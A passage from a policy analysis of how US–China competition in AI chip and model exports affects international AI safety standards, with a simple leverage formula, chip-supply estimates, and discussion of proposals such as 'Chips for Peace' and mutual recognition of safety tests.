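| What developers disclose | G7 code and reporting system | Shared by some countries, but weak |
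| Automated tests of ability | The testing network's guide | Shared by some countries, but weak |
| Scientific advice on risks | UN panel, over American objections | Shared but weak |
| Safety tests for agents | Joint research on methods | Missing |
| Test results that should stop a release, including of open weights | No international agreement | Missing |
| Acceptance of foreign safety tests | Proposals from China and Costa Rica | Missing |

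Shared but weak standards are the most common kind. Rival standards are rare on any reasonable count, though the exact numbers depend on how finely one divides the subjects. The clearest case of rival standards concerns politics rather than safety. The abandoned facial-recognition draft at the International Telecommunication Union was a similar dispute.

The missing standards are fewer but more important, because they would determine whether a dangerous model reaches the public. Rivalry makes them harder to write but doesn't fully explain their absence, since neither exporter has set a general limit of this kind at home. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. Brookings notes that the order is voluntary and does not mention testing. CAISI has separate agreements to test models from Google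 DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but a bad result does not automatically stop a release. China's compulsory tests for chatbots mostly concern content. Neither government can share such a rule with other countries or attach it to its exports until it decides which test results should keep a model off its own market.

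## Fragmentation or leverage: the cases compared

The United States and China have both attached rules to the AI technology they sell abroad. The table compares the cases by what those rules covered and whether anyone could enforce them.

| What the exporter supplied | Rules that went with it | Do they concern safety? | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese surveillance systems | Few from the seller; some buyers set privacy terms | No | The buyer's own authorities | Action under local law |
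| American AI chips | Licences, customer checks, limits on resale and on renting to Chinese companies | Barely; a rule on securing model weights never took effect | BIS | Loss of later licences, or a place on the Entity List |
| American AI Exports Program packages | No Chinese suppliers; the sellers describe their cybersecurity | Only through cybersecurity | Commerce, before the sale | None set by the programme |
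| American chips for the Gulf | Site security, customer checks, reporting; G42 also dropped Chinese equipment | Not in the published terms, beyond a mention of "responsible AI" | BIS, and Microsoft for G42 | Loss of later deliveries |
| Chinese training and matchmaking, with the Action Plan and WAICO | Proposals for risk tests and shared certificates | Partly | Nobody | None |
| Chinese open-weight models | Political refusals; in one case, less cyberattack material in training | A little | Whoever runs the copy | None |
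| American hosted models | Bans on dangerous uses and on some regions | Yes, in part | The supplier | A closed account |
| Technology from both sides in Malaysia and Kenya | American chip rules in Malaysia; European-style laws in both, one still a draft | Malaysia's draft law, in part | National regulators | For Malaysia, tighter licensing or higher tariffs |
| Shared tests and standards (no sale) | Voluntary guides and management standards | Yes | Testing institutes and auditors | At most a lost certificate |

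Safety rules rarely carry a serious penalty. BIS can penalize a buyer severely, but its rules mostly cover where chips go and who uses them. The Action Plan has the most ambitious safety proposals, but a country that ignores them loses nothing. The main exception is American companies' usage policies, which neither government wrote.

### A simple condition for leverage

A short formula illustrates what a buyer would weigh before breaking a condition, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real country.

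Let V be the value of continued supply, A the value of the buyer's best fallback after a cut-off, C the cost of keeping the condition, and p the chance that the exporter detects a breach and punishes it. A buyer that keeps the condition gets V − C. One that breaks it gets V if nothing happens and A if the exporter cuts it off, which averages V − p × (V − A). Keeping the condition therefore pays when:

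C < p × (V − A)

The table starts with V = 100, A = 40 and p = 0.5, and then changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Calculation | Highest cost the buyer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One exporter threatens to cut off supply | 0.5 × (100 − 40) | 30 |
| A rival offers a good substitute | 0.5 × (100 − 80) | 10 |
| Both exporters would cut off a breach | 0.5 × (100 − 5) | 47.5 |
| The buyer has a 20% chance of losing supply even if it complies | (0.5 − 0.2) × (100 − 40) | 18 |

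A rival with a good product can remove two-thirds of an exporter's leverage, even if it does nothing about the condition the exporter imposes. Arbitrary restrictions also weaken that leverage because good conduct then protects the buyer less, as Anthropic's foreign customers and Malaysia both found in 2026.

The formula also shows why a signature is weak evidence of leverage. Suppose complying with a condition lowers the buyer's payoff by 50. With the starting figures, a buyer that complies ends up with 50, which is more than the 40 it would have with no deal, but it can expect 70 if it signs and then cheats.

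Governments do not calculate this precisely. Part of C is political, since a minister may refuse a condition that is easy to meet if it looks like submission to a foreign power. And p depends on the exporter's willingness to enforce its conditions as well as on its inspectors, which is why Microsoft's large investments in the UAE weaken its leverage over G42.

### Chips

The size of the fallback for chips depends mainly on how many China can make. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, against about 23 million for Nvidia's output. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% given the uncertainty.

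Other estimates are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under very generous assumptions about its factories. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates China's total production of computing power at 1–2% of America's this year.

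For the largest buyers, American leverage is probably as overwhelming as these shares suggest. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 processor, on which the GB300 is based, has 6.75 times the theoretical computing power of Huawei's Ascend 950. At that ratio, replacing the 35,000 chips in G42's first licence would take about 236,000 Ascends, close to a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output.

Huawei is a better fallback for a smaller buyer. In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a $494 million national AI project but had not announced a supplier (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). If Malaysia spent the entire budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a newer model, it would buy fewer than 25,000, or under 2% of Huawei's output. Beijing might well spare that many for a customer it wanted, despite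 the shortage at home. Huawei has also explored the Egyptian market (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

Washington can make this fallback less attractive by warning buyers against it. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, points out that the earlier American warning covered the chips Malaysia was considering, so a buyer has to weigh their value against the risk of a penalty.

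Huawei also began selling overseas customers cloud access to large clusters of Ascend 950 chips on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), two months after the service launched in China. Foreign customers no longer need their own data centres to use the chips. But Huawei can stop the service, so a government that rents from it to escape American conditions gives a new supplier similar power over it.

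The buyer's intended use matters as much as the number of chips it needs. The speed of running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks the best version of the Ascend 950 may match the B300 in memory speed per dollar. Training a leading model is far harder on Chinese hardware, partly because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

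This pattern is rather favourable to safety because the United States has the most leverage over anyone who wants to train a very powerful model outside China, and a testing rule would be most useful there. It has much less leverage over a ministry that wants to run a chatbot.

American leverage over chips should also last for some years. About a third of the Huawei Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that leading AI chips use. This memory was either stockpiled before American controls tightened or smuggled since, and the stockpile is running out. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. On an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia makes now. That would be plenty for most third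 countries, but only if Chinese customers didn't buy them all.

### Hosted models and open weights

The supplier of a hosted model can see every request, so p can be high. Unlike a chip seller, it can also threaten to stop updating the model, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a model running in a local data centre falls behind without updates. But the threat is weak against the many customers who could switch to another company's model or a Chinese open-weight one and lose little. With p = 0.9 and a fallback worth A = 80, such a customer would accept costs of up to 18. A bank that relied on the best model to find flaws in its software might put its fallback at 50 and accept up to 45.

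Open weights are close to the opposite extreme, because a buyer who is cut off loses only later versions and support. If V is 100, the copy already in hand might be worth 90, so the buyer would lose 10. With a 5% chance that the developer notices a breach and acts on it, the buyer would accept a burden of only 0.5 to comply.

But most users of the largest open-weight models have to rent machines to run them. BIS could require foreign data centres to keep certain safeguards on every model they host, including Chinese ones, as a condition of receiving American chips. The rule would not cover small models run on office computers, and checking compliance would mean monitoring what customers do, which many governments would resent.

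### The case that rivalry fragments standards

People who expect fragmentation can point to commercial and political ties that strengthen each other. Software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to run on Huawei's, so an early purchase shapes later ones. Leicht reports in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that the UAE's deal includes obligations not to switch to Chinese technology. In September 2024, China and 53 African countries adopted a joint declaration on speeding up technological development, which the Atlantic Council sees as part of a strategy to embed China's model of AI governance. After ten years of such ties, officials and auditors trained by one side might reject the other side's certificates out of habit, even if no law required it.

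The evidence so far is against a clean split between American and Chinese blocs. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, in a Georgetown University journal, describes African governments choosing partners separately for different parts of their farming sectors, drawing on American start-ups and technical innovation and on Chinese infrastructure, training and applied research. The joint declaration did not create a bloc either. By the end of July 2026, only 13 African countries had signed the WAICO agreement, about a quarter of those that had joined the declaration two years earlier.

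Even without the rivalry, the world would not have had a single set of rules. CSIS's *An Open Door* notes that the EU, the United Nations, the African Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, all issued AI governance frameworks within about a year. These frameworks all emphasized transparency, trustworthiness and responsibility, so multiple frameworks need not mean incompatible rules.

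Countries that use incompatible chips can still share safety standards, because a laboratory can ask a model the same questions about viruses whether it runs on Nvidia or Huawei hardware. The fragmentation argument is more convincing about the future, because governments have yet to write most of the tests that other governments might later refuse to recognise.

### The case that rivalry creates leverage

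On a more hopeful view, a country that equips the world's data centres can influence how people use them. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that the leading supplier of computing power "will wield critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". Competition could increase this influence by giving each government a reason to build abroad and to offer generous terms that it could later threaten to withdraw.

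The Gulf agreements and Malaysia's chip permits support part of this argument. In both cases, buyers changed their conduct because they wanted American chips or feared American penalties. But a competing exporter also gives every buyer a better alternative, so two exporters do not have twice the leverage of one. Egan herself warns that too much restriction could alienate allies and encourage other suppliers, and notes that even close allies have called for computing power from outside the United States.

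Buyers can gain leverage too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can tax, inspect and negotiate with a company that has invested in a data centre on its soil. They think that a country or bloc hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could do real harm by threatening to take it offline. They estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to build in the UAE and 24 in the United States, which gives American companies in a hurry a reason to stay on good terms with the UAE's government. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that some countries specialise in one part of the supply chain, such as a hardware component, so that others depend on them.

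A buyer with that much influence can refuse safety conditions or demand them. A host government could ask an American company to test the models it runs there and report accidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that provide the infrastructure to have a substantial say over which safety evaluations developers must do. None of the agreements with the Gulf has yet publicly shown a host country having that kind of say.

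### Competition that lowers conditions

Competition might also lead both exporters to ask less of buyers. If China improves its offer enough, a buyer will refuse an American condition it would otherwise have accepted, and American officials may drop the condition to save the sale.

Many supporters of American exports want to move fast for this reason. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) calls for the United States to become the world's default supplier before China has a credible alternative. Negotiating conditions takes time, and Winter-Levy reports that Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for its licences in the UAE, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. According to his Emirati sources, Chinese officials cited the delays as evidence that Washington was arrogant and unreliable.

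Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, set very light terms for the Exports Program and exempted its main Emirati customers from licensing. China's draft export rules would grant open-source releases a licence almost automatically, which would help Chinese developers keep foreign users.

But competition cannot explain everything. BIS tightened its rules on Chinese customers in November 2026, two weeks before Huawei's new service went on sale abroad. If fear of losing buyers were decisive, BIS should have loosened those rules too. Competition also does not explain why the Gulf agreements lack safety conditions, since Chinese chips were too scarce in 2025 to be a serious alternative. Competition is more likely to remove conditions that an exporter barely cares about, and so far these have included safety conditions.

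Suppliers sometimes tighten their own rules, too. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro while competing hard for foreign users. Some buyers will prefer the stricter product. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may see a safety test as a benefit, which makes C negative and a threat unnecessary.

Buyers' use of the technology creates a different danger. Advocates of strict control, whose views Winter-Levy summarises, worry that exporting huge clusters of chips will help more countries join the race to build advanced AI. A race among four or five competitors would leave each of them less time for testing than a race between two. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the related argument that democracies should keep a clear lead, because a tight race increases the pressure to cut corners. That argument supports selling computing power to close allies much more than it supports sales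 meant only to keep Huawei out.

### "Chips for Peace" and related proposals

The best-known plan to use exports for safety comes from Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, borrowed the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on nuclear energy. The United States and its democratic allies would start the arrangement, and most states willing to follow its rules could join. Members would make three commitments:

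- to regulate the most advanced AI at home, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks;
- to share the benefits, especially with poorer members, for example through subsidised access to models, dedicated computing power or cash;
- to stop non-members from undercutting the rules, using export controls on chips and possibly on cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

An international organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would also assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A country that persistently broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models. If tests showed that a model lacked dangerous abilities, it would stay outside the system and be left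 to national law.

Other proposals would use chips in a similar way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a regime modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries agree on lists of sensitive goods and each enforces its own export controls. Washington could also start with individual deals. Winter-Levy reports that O'Keefe and Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the RAND research organisation, want Washington to use export licences to promote safety norms. Buyers might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft or set up a national safety institute.

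Unlike the published American agreements, all of these plans include a safety condition backed by the possible loss of supply. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* found some early international standards for AI but little oversight or certification. That was still largely true three years later, so these plans would fill a gap, though it is much less certain that governments would carry them out.

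The first difficulty for the United States is credibility. O'Keefe's plan requires Washington to impose binding safety rules on its own developers before demanding them of others, but in 2026 Washington's arrangement for seeing powerful models before release was still voluntary. O'Keefe also worries that governments would go easy on their national champions. They might be just as lenient towards a military partner. After the UAE helped in the war with Iran, Washington seems unlikely to stop all chip deliveries because an Emirati laboratory skipped a test. Smaller penalties, such as a delayed shipment, would be more credible.

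Verification is also unsolved. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspections took decades to develop, and that nobody knows whether devices built into chips could reliably show how a determined state had used the chips. Enriched uranium gives an inspector fairly good evidence of what it could be used for, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one.

Many buyers would call the approach coercive. One industry source told Winter-Levy that national chip quotas would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusted each country. Leicht thinks clauses against Chinese technology may drive away governments that care about their sovereignty, though he accepts such clauses for untrustworthy buyers. He suggests letting customers run open-source models on the hardware or take over parts of it after a few years. Both concessions would reduce the exporter's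 control, but a buyer that felt less trapped might be more willing to accept a narrow safety rule.

O'Keefe proposes rewarding compliance and giving poorer members a strong role in designing the benefits. This is better than simply calling the rules fair, but the form of the benefits matters. If a country can keep chips and model weights after leaving, it has less to fear from expulsion. Access to hosted models is valuable and would end when a country left, but governments worried about sovereignty trust this form of help least, especially since June 2026.

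If the conditions became too heavy, richer buyers could build a substitute. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. The largest American technology companies will spend more than that on computing clusters in 2026 alone, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Europe, Japan and Canada together might be able to afford such a huge sum, but Kenya could not. The poorest buyers would therefore feel the pressure most, though they have the least to do with training dangerous models. A rule that applied only to very large training clusters would avoid some of this unfairness.

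China could weaken the plan from outside. O'Keefe expected it to compete by offering aid with fewer conditions, and thought the system would suffer badly if China built its own chip industry and stayed out. On the latest figures, Chinese chips are not an immediate threat to a rule about large training runs, but they are already a problem for rules that cover small purchases.

Including China would greatly increase leverage if both exporters kept to the agreement. In the example, a joint cut-off reduces the fallback to 5, and the buyer accepts costs up to 47.5. But each exporter would be tempted to sell to a customer the other had dropped. With an even chance that the rival would break the agreement and restore the fallback of 80, the average fallback would be 42.5 and the limit would fall to about 29, slightly lower than when one exporter acted alone against a buyer with an ordinary fallback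 of 40. Under a joint rule, Washington and Beijing would therefore need a way to check each other's sales as well as the buyer's conduct.

### Mutual recognition of tests

Mutual recognition of safety tests would make a safety condition cheaper for buyers to meet, so less leverage would be needed to get them to comply. Suppose the United States and China each require a separate test, each test costs a buyer 8, and the buyer will accept total costs of no more than 10. The buyer will not pay for both tests, which would cost 16. If each government accepts the other's test, the buyer pays 8 once and has a reason to comply. China and Costa Rica have both proposed mutual recognition, but neither has explained how to settle a dispute over a bad certificate.

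Developers might take their models to the most lenient laboratory, and even honest laboratories can disagree, as the international testing network found. The member reviews in "Chips for Peace" suggest a partial remedy. Governments could repeat a sample of one another's tests and suspend recognition of any laboratory whose results they could not reproduce. Even allies would need these checks, and the United States and China would need them much more.

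Recognition also raises fewer sovereignty problems than an export ban. A country could accept a foreign test result on cyberattacks and still apply its own rules on privacy, elections or political speech. But a small ministry with no testers of its own would need some right to see the evidence behind a certificate.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose common standards for transparency and incident reports among democracies. Such a group could move faster than one that included China, but its certificates might not cover the Chinese models that many third countries use. Open-weight models would be a sensible place to start cooperation between the United States and China. An American and a Chinese laboratory could download the same model, run the same hacking test and compare results before either government promised to accept anything.
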